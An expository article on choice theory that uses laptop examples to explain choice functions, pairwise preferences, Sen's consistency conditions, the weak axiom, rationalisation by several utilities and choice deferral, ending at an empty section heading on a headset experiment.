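# Choice Functions and Pairwise Preferences: Learning from Choices among Many Options and from Two-Way Comparisons

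## Choice functions and pairwise preferences defined

A pairwise preference is a person's judgement that one of two options is better, or that neither is. A choice function gives the set of options the person would choose from every menu they could be offered, and that set may contain more than one option. Economists use both to describe consumers and voters, statisticians fit models to both, and developers train language models on people's comparisons of written responses. Twenty options form 190 pairs but more than a million menus, so it matters a good deal whether someone who knows the person's preference for every pair can work out their choices from the other menus.

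A buyer is choosing among four laptops, each scored from 0 to 10 for speed and for battery life: a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10), c = (4, 4) and d = (3, 3). Laptop a is very fast but has to stay plugged in, while b is slow but runs all day. Laptops c and d are mediocre at both, with c slightly ahead of d on each score. The buyer's choice depends on how they trade speed against battery life, and on whether they are willing to trade them at all.

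### Strict preference and utility

Write x ≻ y when a person holds x to be strictly better than y. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call the relation ≻ a strict preference when it has two properties:

- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then it is false that y ≻ x.
- Negative transitivity: if x ≻ y, then for any other option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y, or both.

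Put more simply, negative transitivity means that if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Asymmetry and negative transitivity together imply ordinary transitivity. Suppose that x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Since x ≻ y, negative transitivity gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Asymmetry rules out z ≻ y because y ≻ z, so x ≻ z. Strict preferences therefore cannot form a cycle.

If neither of two options beats the other, the person is indifferent between them. Negative transitivity implies that indifference is also transitive, which is a demanding requirement. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, gives the example of sugar in coffee. A drinker may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms for every n, yet care a lot about the difference between one microgram and ten million. The definition excludes these tastes, even though there is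 nothing odd about them.

A utility function u for ≻ assigns a number to each option so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if ≻ is asymmetric and negatively transitive. If a utility function exists, ≻ has both properties because "greater than" has them among numbers. Conversely, suppose ≻ has both properties, and let u(x) be the number of options that x beats. If x ≻ y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so u(x) > u(y). If x does not beat y, then by negative transitivity y beats everything that x beats, so u(x) is at most u(y). Infinite sets of options need further conditions, which the economist Gérard Debreu studied in 1954.

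A buyer who adds the two scores has utilities of 10, 10, 8 and 6 for a, b, c and d. This buyer is indifferent between a and b, prefers either of them to c, and prefers c to d. Squaring the utilities gives 100, 100, 64 and 36, which represent the same preference because only the order of the numbers has meaning. The gap from a to c equals the gap from c to d with the original utilities but exceeds it with the squared ones, so a utility function of this kind does not measure strength of preference.

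Suppose a buyer refuses to trade speed against battery life and considers one laptop better than another only if it scores higher on both. Among the four laptops, this gives only one preference, c ≻ d. The relation is asymmetric and transitive but not negatively transitive, because c does not beat a and a does not beat d, even though c ≻ d. No utility function can represent it, because u(a) would have to equal both u(c) and u(d) while u(c) was greater than u(d).

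### Choice functions

A choice function C assigns to each menu A a subset C(A) of A. The chosen set C(A) holds the options that the person would be willing to take from A, and the rejected set R(A) = A \ C(A) holds the rest. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit this formulation to a 1990 text by the economist David Kreps. They add the assumption of non-emptiness, that the person finds at least one acceptable option in every menu. Strictly speaking, their map covers all finite sets of options, and these include the empty set, from which nobody can choose anything. Non-emptiness can therefore apply only to nonempty menus. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, avoid the difficulty by admitting only nonempty sets of options in the first place. (Whether a real person always finds something acceptable is a different matter, and a disputed one.)

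Authors define "choice function" differently. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use the term only for a rule that takes exactly one option from each menu, and many economists call the set-valued version a choice correspondence. Border allows a choice function to select several options or none. The term has a different meaning in set theory's axiom of choice, where it refers to a rule that selects one member from every set in a collection. The existence of such a rule is in question only for infinite collections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*.

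Offered all four laptops, the buyer who adds scores would take a or b, so C({a, b, c, d}) = {a, b} and the rejected set is {c, d}. The buyer who refuses to trade would reject only d, which c beats on both scores, so that buyer's chosen set is {a, b, c}. Both buyers keep a and b, but the adding buyer is indifferent between them, while the other buyer finds them incomparable. Border illustrates this difference with a choice between holidays in Cork and in Ayr, where a person can lack any feeling that relates the two. If the battery score of a rises from 0 to 1, the adding buyer drops b, but the buyer who refuses to trade still keeps both.

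Incomparability can come from ignorance as well as from conflicting criteria, as Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) point out in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*. Someone who does not yet know whether the new laptop will run simulations or office software may be unable to pick a single best one, even if knowing the use would determine the choice. They argue for set-valued choice because a model that always returns one best option cannot represent this indecision.

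The theory grew out of consumer economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the economics of consumer demand without utility, using only what people buy at given prices and incomes. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if a person buys one bundle of goods when another is affordable, the person never buys the other when the first is affordable. Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to chains of purchases in 1950 and showed that the resulting theory was equivalent to the utility theory Samuelson had hoped to replace. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proposed simplifying the theory by considering choices from all finite sets, not only from the sets of goods a budget allows. Bossert and Suzumura, who trace this history, note that Amartya Sen later achieved the same simplification by adding sets of two and three options to the budget sets. Herman Chernoff's 1954 work and Sen's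 1971 work are standard references for the consistency conditions that connect choices from different menus.

### Three kinds of data

A chosen set is hard to observe. Someone buying a laptop normally buys only one, so the seller never learns whether another would have done as well. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of data that a researcher might collect about the same person and menu.

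**The full chosen set.** The researcher learns C(A) and hence R(A). Border suggests obtaining C(A) in a laboratory by asking people to eliminate the options they do not choose and treating whatever remains as the chosen set. Researchers cannot do this with purchases or ballots. Pooling repeated choices is a doubtful substitute. If a person eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, the chosen set from the cafeteria's menu might contain all three dishes, but the person could just as well have chosen a single plan for the week. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, finds pooling unsatisfactory because a model ought to describe any variation in choices from one occasion to the next, perhaps as a probability distribution.

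The researcher may see only one member of C(A). If the adding buyer takes a from the four laptops, the chosen set could be any of the eight subsets of the menu that contain a, and {a, b} is only one of them. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, represent a person's observed picks by the set of all choice functions that could have produced them. That set contains only one choice function when the researcher knows every chosen set in full. They say that most abstract choice theory follows Marcel Richter in assuming that researchers know the full chosen set, while empirical work on consumers follows Sydney Afriat in assuming that they see only some of the options a person would accept.

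Dean points out a consequence of this difference. If a researcher sees one pick from every menu, no set of picks can refute the hypothesis that the person always takes one of the best options under some preference, because a person who is indifferent among all options can pick anything from any menu. The researcher could rule out indifference by assumption, but Dean regards this as harsh, since a person who does not care about the colour of a screwdriver's handle may take the red one today and the blue one tomorrow without being irrational. For purchases, the researcher can make a milder assumption, that for any bundle some slightly different bundle is better. Any bundle that costs strictly less than the one the person bought must then be worse, since otherwise the person could have afforded a bundle better than the one they bought.

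In a ranking, the person puts the options in order, wholly or in part, as when users list their ten favourite films. A complete ranking without ties gives the preference for every pair, including all six pairs among four laptops. If forced to break the tie between a and b, the adding buyer might write down a, b, c, d. A researcher could then tell that c beats d, which the chosen set {a, b} does not show because c and d were both rejected. The ranking would not show that a and b were equally good, or how far down the list the buyer would have been willing to go.

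These distinctions are smaller on a menu of two options. A single pick from {a, b} gives the same information as a strict ranking of a and b, but a chosen set also allows the answer "either". Forced-choice surveys remove that answer, so when the adding buyer picks a over b in one, the pick does not show that a is better.

### From preference to choice and back

Given a preference, there is an obvious way to construct a choice function: keep whatever nothing else in the menu beats. In symbols,

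C(A) = {x in A : there is no y in A with y ≻ x}.

If ≻ is a strict preference, this set is never empty on a finite menu. If we start from any option and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one, we never visit an option twice, because ≻ has no cycles. Since the menu is finite, we must eventually reach an option that nothing beats.

The rule also gives sensible answers for the buyer who refuses to trade speed against battery life, although that buyer's relation is not a strict preference in the full sense. The exact wording matters here because Border distinguishes maximal options, which nothing in the menu beats, from greatest options, which are at least as good as everything in the menu. For the adding buyer, the maximal and greatest laptops are the same, a and b. For the buyer who refuses to trade, suppose that "at least as good" means scoring at least as high on both counts. Then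 none of the four laptops is at least as good as all the others, so there is no greatest one, but a, b and c are all maximal.

Choices from two-option menus define a pairwise preference, with x ≻ y when C({x, y}) = {x}. This definition requires the full chosen set, because a person forced to pick one option could pick x while being indifferent between x and y. If C is constructed from an asymmetric relation by the rule above, the definition recovers that relation exactly, because the rule leaves only x from {x, y} if and only if x beats y.

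If we derive pairwise preferences from a choice function and then use them to rebuild a choice function, we may not recover the original. Suppose that a buyer would take only a from {a, b, c} but only b from {a, b}. The choice from the pair gives b ≻ a. The rule then rejects a from any menu that contains b, including {a, b, c}, where a was the buyer's only choice. Border uses a choice function of this kind to show that some choices maximise no preference. The definition of a choice function allows such choices because it does not require what a person takes from one menu to be consistent with what they take from another.

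With four laptops and non-emptiness, the definition allows 26,254,935 choice functions, because each of the six pairs has three possible chosen sets, each of the four triples has seven, and the full menu has fifteen. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of answers about the pairs, and each fits 36,015 choice functions. But there are only 75 strict preferences over four options, one for each way to order them with ties allowed. If a person is known to have one of these preferences and to keep every option that no other option on the menu beats, their six answers about pairs determine all their remaining choices.

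## When answers about pairs settle every larger choice

A person's answers about pairs can determine their other choices even when no utility function describes the person. For example, the buyer who refuses to trade speed against battery life takes every laptop that nothing else on the menu beats, so six answers about pairs determine the choice from any menu of the four laptops. In 1971 Amartya Sen showed that answers about pairs determine larger choices in this way exactly when the choice function satisfies two conditions, one about shrinking a menu and one about merging two menus.

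### Contraction and expansion

Contraction consistency requires that if a person takes an option from a menu, they also take it from any smaller menu that contains it:

if A′ ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ A′ ⊆ C(A′).

Equivalently, a person who rejects an option keeps rejecting it as the menu grows. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, give the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses brownies when there is also chocolate mousse. This breaks the condition because the diner rejects brownies from the smaller menu but takes them from the larger one. Economists also call the condition Chernoff's condition or Sen's alpha. Border notes that John Nash had used it earlier under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Models of random choice use that name for a different assumption about odds.

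Experimenters have observed people violating contraction consistency, and doing so is sometimes reasonable. Sen imagined a modest guest who will not take the largest slice of cake. The guest chooses a medium slice over a large one, but takes the large one when a very large slice is also available. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest describing each option as a slice together with the slices it leaves for others. This removes the inconsistency, but answers about pairs no longer help predict choices from larger sets, because taking the large slice and leaving one other is a different option from taking it and leaving two.

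Expansion consistency, or Sen's gamma, concerns merged menus. If a person takes an option from each of two menus, they must also take it from the two combined:

C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B).

Suppose a diner is happy to order either wine from any list of two, but avoids the cheapest on a list of three for fear of looking stingy. This breaks the condition because the diner accepts the cheapest wine alongside each of the others separately but rejects it alongside both.

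Together, contraction consistency and expansion consistency ensure that choices from pairs determine choices from larger menus. Call an option unbeaten in A if the person would take it from every pair that it forms with another member of A. Contraction consistency implies that the person takes only unbeaten options from A, and expansion consistency implies that they take every unbeaten option. Schwartz combined the two conditions into one in 1976: for any option x in both A and B, the person takes x from A ∪ B if and only if they take it from A and from B.

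### Sen's theorem

Suppose that a person takes something from every finite menu. Sen's result is that the equation

C(A) = {x in A : x is in C({x, y}) for every other y in A}

holds for every menu A if and only if C satisfies contraction and expansion consistency. The proof has four short steps.

1. Assume the equation, and suppose the person takes x from A. Then x is unbeaten in A, so it is also unbeaten in any smaller menu that contains it, and the person takes it there too. This is contraction consistency.
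2. Assume the equation, and suppose the person takes x from both A and B. No member of A beats x and no member of B does, so x is unbeaten in A ∪ B and the person takes it. This is expansion consistency.
3. Now assume the two conditions instead, and suppose the person takes x from A. For any other y in A, the pair {x, y} is a smaller menu containing x, so by contraction consistency the person takes x from the pair.
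4. Assume the two conditions, and suppose x is unbeaten in A, whose other members are y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The person takes x from {x, y₁} and from {x, y₂}, so by expansion consistency they take it from {x, y₁, y₂}. Merging this menu with {x, y₃} brings in y₃, and so on until the menu is A. If x is the only member of A, the person takes it because they always take something.

A computer-checked version of this argument appears in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Choice_Functions*. Step 4 works only because the menu is finite. Suppose someone choosing among whole numbers accepts everything on every menu, except that they reject 0 whenever the menu is infinite. Both conditions hold, but you couldn't tell from this person's choices on pairs, or on any finite menus, that they ever reject 0.

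The two conditions rule out cycles. If a person chooses only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only z from {x, z}, then contraction consistency forbids choosing any of the three from {x, y, z}, and the person would have to choose nothing. Committees that vote on pairs can produce such a cycle. If one member ranks the options x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The committee must choose something from the three, and whatever it chooses will break contraction consistency.

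A cycle is also the only evidence from pairs that can count against the conditions. If the answers contain no cycle, the rule "take whatever is unbeaten" always selects at least one option and satisfies both conditions. But the same answers fit choice functions that break the conditions on larger menus, so a researcher who asks only about pairs can never confirm that those answers settle the larger choices, however many people they ask.

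A person can also meet the conditions without being sensible. Border imagines someone so afraid of odd numbers that they prefer $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person takes $1,001 from the menu {$1, $1,001} but $2 when all three sums are available, and a researcher could predict both choices from the person's preferences between pairs.

### When a single utility is enough

Contraction and expansion consistency do not imply that the person has a utility function. That requires replacing expansion consistency with a stronger condition, Sen's beta. It says that if a person would take either x or y from a menu, then after options are added they would still take either one or would take neither. The buyer who refuses to trade one score off against the other violates beta. This buyer would take either laptop a = (10, 0) or laptop d = (3, 3). If c = (4, 4) joins the menu, the buyer still accepts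 a but rejects d, because c beats d on both scores. Beta would be reasonable if accepting both a and d meant that they were equally good, but this buyer accepts both because neither beats the other on both scores.

Contraction consistency and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Samuelson first proposed for consumers' purchases. For choices from finite menus, Brandt and Harrenstein state it as follows:

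if B ⊆ A and C(A) ∩ B is not empty, then C(B) = C(A) ∩ B.

The equation means that when the menu shrinks and at least one of the chosen options remains, the person takes exactly the chosen options that remain. Contraction consistency ensures that they take all of these, and beta ensures that they take nothing else. Conversely, both conditions follow directly from the equation.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that a choice function satisfies the weak axiom exactly when a complete and transitive preference generates it. On a finite set of options, this means that the person maximises a single utility, with ties allowed. To prove that the axiom is enough, let x ≿ y mean that the person would take x from {x, y}. The main task is to show that this relation is transitive, which *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) does using a menu of three. Suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z. If the person takes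 z from {x, y, z}, they must also take y, and if they take y, they must also take x. They must take at least one option, so they take x. By contraction consistency, they would also take x from {x, z}, so x ≿ z.

We still have to show that the person takes every greatest option. Suppose x ≿ z for every z in A, and let y be an option the person takes from A. The person takes y from {x, y} by contraction consistency, and takes x from that pair because x ≿ y. Since they take y from A, they must also take x from A, by beta.

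The argument for transitivity needs menus of three as well as pairs. In Border's example, a person faces only the menus {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}, and chooses x, y and z respectively. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, since no two options appear together on more than one menu, but no transitive preference fits them. Border notes that the theorem needs observations from every pair and every triple, but not from every larger menu.

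### Aizerman's condition and several utilities

A person who cares about several things may still choose in an orderly way. Aizerman's condition requires that removing rejected options from a menu never adds anything to the chosen set:

if C(A) ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, then C(A′) ⊆ C(A).

Sen's two conditions do not guarantee this. Suppose a buyer scores three other laptops for speed, battery life and screen: p = (2, 3, 1), q = (1, 2, 3) and r = (2, 1, 2). One laptop beats another if it wins on more scores than it loses. Then p beats q by two scores to one, q beats r by two to one, and p and r tie, with equal speed and one win each. Only p is unbeaten, so the buyer takes p. If the shop sells out of q, however, the buyer would take either p or r, so removing a laptop the buyer had rejected makes another one acceptable.

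Contraction consistency and Aizerman's condition together have a useful consequence. When rejected options leave the menu, contraction consistency keeps all the chosen options in the chosen set and Aizerman's condition keeps everything else out, so the chosen set stays the same. It follows that a person can choose in rounds without affecting the result:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Charles Plott introduced this property, path independence, in 1973. Alva and Doğan derive it in two steps. By contraction consistency, if the person takes an option from A ∪ B, they also take it from A or from B. They therefore reject every option in A ∪ B that is outside C(A) ∪ C(B), and removing those options doesn't change their choice. Alva and Doğan also prove the converse, so path independence is equivalent to the pair of conditions. The choices of the buyer of p, q and r are not path independent. If the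 buyer sees p and q in one shop and keeps p, then finds r in another, they end up willing to take p or r, but they would have taken only p if all three laptops had been in one shop.

Path independence matters in practice for matching students to schools, which Alva and Doğan study. In this setting, the chosen set is a class that a school admits together, not a list of acceptable alternatives. The standard algorithm has students apply in rounds, and it relies on schools not later wanting applicants they have already rejected.

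Benavoli and Azzimonti connect the conditions to utilities with two theorems from a 1985 survey by the economist Hervé Moulin. Each theorem describes a different way of choosing with several utilities u₁, …, u_d.

- Choices are Pareto-rationalisable if, for some set of utilities, the person rejects x exactly when some single rival on the menu is better than x on all of them. A choice function has this form if and only if it satisfies contraction consistency, expansion consistency and Aizerman's condition.
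- Choices are pseudo-rationalisable if, for some set of utilities, the person takes exactly the options that come first on at least one of them. A choice function has this form if and only if it satisfies contraction consistency and Aizerman's condition.

Moulin states in the abstract of *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985) that none of the paper's main results is original. The characterisation of pseudo-rationalisable choice goes back to work that Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski published in 1981.

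In the theorem about Pareto-rationalisable choice, Aizerman's condition makes the pairwise preference transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. By contraction consistency, the person rejects y and z from {x, y, z} and takes only x. Under Aizerman's condition, removing the rejected y cannot bring z into the chosen set, so the person takes only x from {x, z}, which means x ≻ z. On a finite set, we can represent any asymmetric and transitive relation by several complete rankings. Each ranking puts x above y whenever x ≻ y, and if neither beats the other, one ranking puts x higher and another puts y higher. An option is then above x in every ranking exactly when it beats x. Numbering the places in each ranking gives the utilities.

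Conversely, suppose a person follows the Pareto rule. The rule depends only on comparisons between two options, so contraction and expansion consistency hold by Sen's theorem. "Better on every utility" is also a transitive relation, so each rejected option is worse than some chosen one. We can find that chosen option by moving from the rejected option to one that beats it, and repeating until nothing better remains. Since the chosen options stay available when some rejected options are removed, the remaining rejected options are still rejected.

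A construction in the Archive of Formal Proofs finds the rankings behind a pseudo-rationalisable choice function by removing options one at a time. The first option removed is one that the person would take from the full menu. The next is one that they would take from what remains, and this continues until nothing is left. The order of removal is a ranking, and removing different options along the way produces different rankings. Together these rankings reproduce the person's choices.

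- Suppose x is the highest member of A in one of the rankings. When x left, all of A was still present and the person would have taken x from what remained. By contraction consistency, they take x from A.
- Suppose the person takes x from A. Starting from the full menu, keep removing chosen options that lie outside A for as long as there are any. When none is left, everything that the person would take from the remaining menu lies in A. Discarding the rest of that menu therefore leaves the chosen set unchanged, which means that it is C(A) and includes x. Removing x next gives a ranking in which x is the highest member of A.

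In a geometric example of these choices, the options are a finite set of points in space, and the chosen ones are the corners of the shape they span. *Resolutions of Convex Geometries* (2021) describes each corner as the only point at which some linear function reaches its maximum, so every corner comes first on some utility. Removing points that are not corners does not change the corners. However, if three points lie on a line, the middle one is a corner when paired with either of the others but not when all three are present, which violates expansion consistency.

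### The compromise laptop

The same thing happens with laptops. One buyer refuses to trade speed against battery life, and the Pareto rule describes this buyer's choices. A second buyer will use the laptop either at a desk, where only speed matters, or on trains, where only battery life matters. This buyer does not yet know which, and is willing to take any laptop that is best on either speed or battery life. The second buyer's choices are pseudo-rationalisable with the same two utilities.

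| Menu | Reject only if a rival wins on both scores | Take the best on either score |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a, b | a, b |
| {a, c} | a, c | a, c |
| {b, c} | b, c | b, c |
| {a, b, c} | a, b, c | a, b |

Laptop c = (4, 4) has a better battery than a and is faster than b, so it is best on one score in either pair. With all three on the menu, a is the fastest and b lasts the longest, so c is best on neither score. Excluding c takes both a and b, but a question about a pair can include only one of them alongside c. Questions about d = (3, 3) would not distinguish the buyers either, since both prefer c to d and would take either laptop from any other pair. The buyers choose differently from only three of the eleven menus with at least two laptops: {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and the full menu.

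A seller who assumed Sen's conditions would offer c to both buyers, but one of them would not want it. Considering mixed uses as well as pure ones would make no difference for that buyer, at least if the buyer values a mixture by a weighted average of the two scores. Whatever the weights, either a or b averages at least 5, while c always averages 4. If c scored 6 on both counts, it would come first for a buyer who weighted the scores equally.

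The menu {a, b, c} can give stronger evidence against the Pareto rule than against the either-score rule. Once a person has accepted both laptops from each pair, rejecting c from the three contradicts the Pareto rule whatever the utilities, because that rule always satisfies expansion consistency. Taking all three contradicts the either-score rule for these particular scores, but not for every set of utilities. The choices of the buyer who refuses to trade are also pseudo-rationalisable, using three rankings of the four laptops from best to worst: a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; and c, d, a, b. From every menu, this buyer takes exactly the laptops that come first on at least one ranking. The theorems imply that such rankings always exist for Pareto-rationalisable choices, since these satisfy both conditions for pseudo-rationalisable choice as well as expansion consistency. Benavoli and Azzimonti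 provide a statistical model for each rule, so the choice between them matters to anyone fitting several utilities to data.

### How many choice functions the conditions allow

With three options x, y and z, we can check every case. Each of the three pairs has three possible chosen sets and the full menu has seven, which makes 3³ × 7 = 189 choice functions with nonempty values. The 27 combinations of answers about pairs fall into seven patterns. The table shows how many choice functions of each kind fit each pattern. The notation "x ~ y" means the person would take either option from the pair.

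| Answers about pairs | Combinations | Fixed by pairs | Pseudo-rationalisable | Pareto-rationalisable | Single utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ~ y, y ~ z, x ~ z | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x ≻ y, x ~ z, y ~ z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| x ≻ y, x ≻ z, y ~ z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x ≻ z, y ≻ z, x ~ y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, x ~ z | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, x ≻ z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
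| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 13 |

Of the 189 choice functions, 49 satisfy contraction consistency and 93 satisfy expansion consistency. Only 25 satisfy both, one for each combination of pairwise answers without a cycle. Six of these 25 violate Aizerman's condition, and they have the same pattern as laptops p, q and r. The remaining 19 are Pareto-rationalisable. Of these 19, six cannot be represented by a single utility, because one option beats another while the third is comparable with neither.

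The 22 pseudo-rationalisable choice functions are these 19 and three others. The three others all belong to the top row, where the person would take either option from any pair. From the full menu, this person might take all three options or reject any one of them, and the pairwise answers don't determine which. The three laptops a, b and c fall in this row. Every other combination of answers leaves at most one pseudo-rationalisable choice function, so with three options, replacing the Pareto rule with the more general one makes the pairs insufficient only in this row.

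With four options, there are 543 choice functions in which the choices from pairs settle every larger choice. By comparison, 75 come from a single utility, 219 are Pareto-rationalisable and 485 are pseudo-rationalisable. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* identifies path-independent choice functions with convex geometries, which generalise the idea of taking the corners of a set of points. The figure of 485 is known because mathematicians have counted convex geometries.

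Sen's conditions become more useful in practice as the number of options grows. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of at least two options. For three options the numbers are 3 and 4, so asking only about pairs saves one question. For ten options they are 45 and 1,013.

A person with a single utility doesn't have to answer about every pair, because many of the answers follow from others by transitivity. Merge sort can rank twenty options with at most 69 comparisons, even if some are tied. Under the Pareto rule, a researcher may need answers about all 190 pairs. Even if a person has said "either" to 189 of them, the last answer could still be a strict preference, because a relation with only one strict preference is transitive.

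If we know only that a person is pseudo-rationalisable, their answers to all 190 pairs may settle very little about their larger choices. Suppose one person takes the top option from each of two exactly opposite rankings, and another finds every option acceptable on every menu. Both will say "either" to every pair, but from the full menu the first will take two options and the second will take all twenty.

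## The assumption that something can always be chosen

Sen's theorem assumes non-emptiness, meaning that the person chooses something from every menu. A shopper who compares two laptops and goes home without either violates this assumption. Border calls a choice function that satisfies non-emptiness "decisive".

Modellers have good reasons to assume that a person always chooses something. Without this assumption, consistency conditions mean little, because someone who never takes anything from any menu satisfies contraction consistency, expansion consistency and Aizerman's condition. Different versions of the same condition may also no longer be equivalent. For example, a person who takes x from a large menu but nothing from a smaller menu that contains x violates the weak axiom as Brandt and Harrenstein state it, but not Samuelson's original version, which never requires a person to take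 anything. The assumption also suits most experiments and surveys, because they require an answer and so their data never contain an empty chosen set.

*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) lists non-emptiness as a separate axiom and finds very few papers that relax it. Kreps (2012) discusses reasons for relaxing it.

### Cycles and infinite sets

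Suppose a person has a strict relation ≻ and chooses every option that nothing else on the menu beats. They choose something from every menu if and only if ≻ has no cycle, meaning there are no options x₁, …, xₖ with x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ ≻ x₁.

- Suppose there is a cycle, and offer the person exactly the options in it. Each option loses to the one before it, and x₁ loses to xₖ. Nothing is unbeaten, so the person takes nothing.
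- Suppose instead that there is no cycle. As with strict preferences, moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it never leads back to an earlier option, so on a finite menu the moves must end at an unbeaten one.

The relation doesn't have to be transitive. If laptop p beats laptop q, q beats laptop r, and p and r tie, every menu of these laptops still has an unbeaten member.

If people answered questions about pairs arbitrarily, cycles would quickly become common as options were added. With three options, only 2 of the 27 possible combinations of answers contain a cycle. With four options, 186 of 729 do, and with five, 29,768 of 59,049 do, or just over half.

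Groups can produce cycles even when none of their members do, as the committee that voted on pairs showed. If three members each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a majority cycle, or about 6%. For very large committees the figure is about 9%. A committee usually has to decide anyway, so it needs a rule that always chooses at least one option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one that developers of language models often use without naming it. The developers reduce people's votes on each pair of responses to a majority verdict before fitting a model. This in effect ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In a cycle of three, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. The chosen set is no longer empty, but a group indifferent among all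 three would produce the same set.

An infinite set of options may have no best member even without a cycle. If someone who prefers more money may ask for any whole number of dollars, no request is best, because a larger one is always available. Restricting the theory to finite menus avoids the problem, but economists who study consumers can't do that, because a shopper can usually afford infinitely many combinations of goods. They typically assume that utility is continuous and every price is positive. The affordable combinations then form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous utility always has a maximum. If one good were free and the shopper always wanted more of it, no affordable combination would be best.

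### Refusal, indecision and the "none of these" option

People also choose nothing from a menu when there is no cycle and only a few options. One reason is that every option is bad. For example, a job applicant may turn down every offer that pays less than a minimum they have set.

People also sometimes choose nothing because they can't decide. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky told a story in 1993 about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, had trouble choosing between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Psychologists call this choice deferral.

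Deferral doesn't fit the usual interpretation of a rejected option. Benavoli and colleagues take rejection to mean that the person strictly prefers something else on the menu. If Schelling rejected both encyclopedias in this sense, he would have to prefer each to the other.

The usual fix is to add an option called "none of these" to every menu. This works well for the job applicant, who ranks "none" level with a job at the minimum wage. The applicant chooses "none" whenever it is the best option available, so one utility function describes all of the applicant's choices.

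It works badly for Schelling. Call the encyclopedias a and b.

| Books in the shop | Chosen set if it may be empty | Chosen set after adding "none" |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | {a} |
| b | {b} | {b} |
| a and b | empty | {none} |

In the middle column, Schelling's choices satisfy contraction consistency and expansion consistency but violate non-emptiness. The last column treats his indecision as a choice of "none". This restores non-emptiness but violates contraction consistency, because he chooses "none" from {a, b, none} and rejects it from {a, none}. His pairwise choices also become misleading, since he chooses a over "none" and b over "none", yet chooses "none" when all three are available.

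There is a case for calling it incoherent, because Schelling ended up with no encyclopedia, which he liked less than having either one. But leaving a shop is rarely final. "Come back later and choose between a and b" is a different option from "come back later for a", and if we describe them separately the inconsistency disappears. The drawback, as with the modest guest and the cake, is that we can then infer less from choices on one menu about choices on another.

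Gerasimou prefers to leave the chosen set empty when a person defers, and to apply the weak axiom only when the person chooses something. That way, a researcher can still see that someone who sometimes defers is otherwise perfectly consistent. Gerasimou considers it partly a philosophical question whether that person's behaviour as a whole is rational.

### Three models of deferral

Gerasimou gives a separate model for each of three causes of deferral, with axioms that characterise it.

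- Indecision: the person's preference is transitive but may leave some options incomparable. They take an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer.
- Undesirability: the person can rank all the options, but takes the best one only if it is better than a fixed threshold.
- Overload: the person can rank all the options, but defers whenever the menu is too complex, for instance because it has more than a certain number of options. Adding options never makes a menu less complex.

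Adding "none" to every menu creates violations of the weak axiom in the models of indecision and overload, but not in the model of undesirability.

The buyer who refuses to trade speed against battery life prefers c to d and has no other preferences. Under the rule "take whatever is unbeaten", this buyer accepts a, b and c from the full menu. Under Gerasimou's model of indecision, they take c from {c, d} and nothing from any of the other ten menus with at least two laptops. So even if we know all of a person's preferences, we can't predict their choices until we know which rule they follow.

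A question about a and b would show which rule the person follows, provided that it allows both "either" and "neither" as answers. In the model of indecision, a person says "either" when they are indifferent and "neither" when they can't compare the two. A person who follows the unbeaten rule says "either" in both cases.

Even when a person sometimes defers, their choices from pairs can determine their choices from larger menus. In the model of indecision, a person takes x from A exactly when they take x from every pair that x forms with another member of A. This is the equation in Sen's theorem, and it still holds without non-emptiness. It also holds in the model of undesirability for menus of at least two options. It fails in the model of overload. Someone who can cope with two options but not three will take x from {x, y} and {x, z} but nothing from {x, y, z}, which violates expansion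 consistency.

Indecision and overload can produce the same choices. For example, both models fit a person who takes w from {w, x} and y from {y, z}, but takes nothing from any other pair or any larger menu. One way to tell them apart is to add an option that is clearly better than all the others to a menu from which the person took nothing. An undecided person will take the new option, while an overloaded person will still take nothing. Gerasimou cites research reviews in which the overload effect disappears when a dominant option is added to a large menu, as the indecision model predicts.

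### An experiment with headsets

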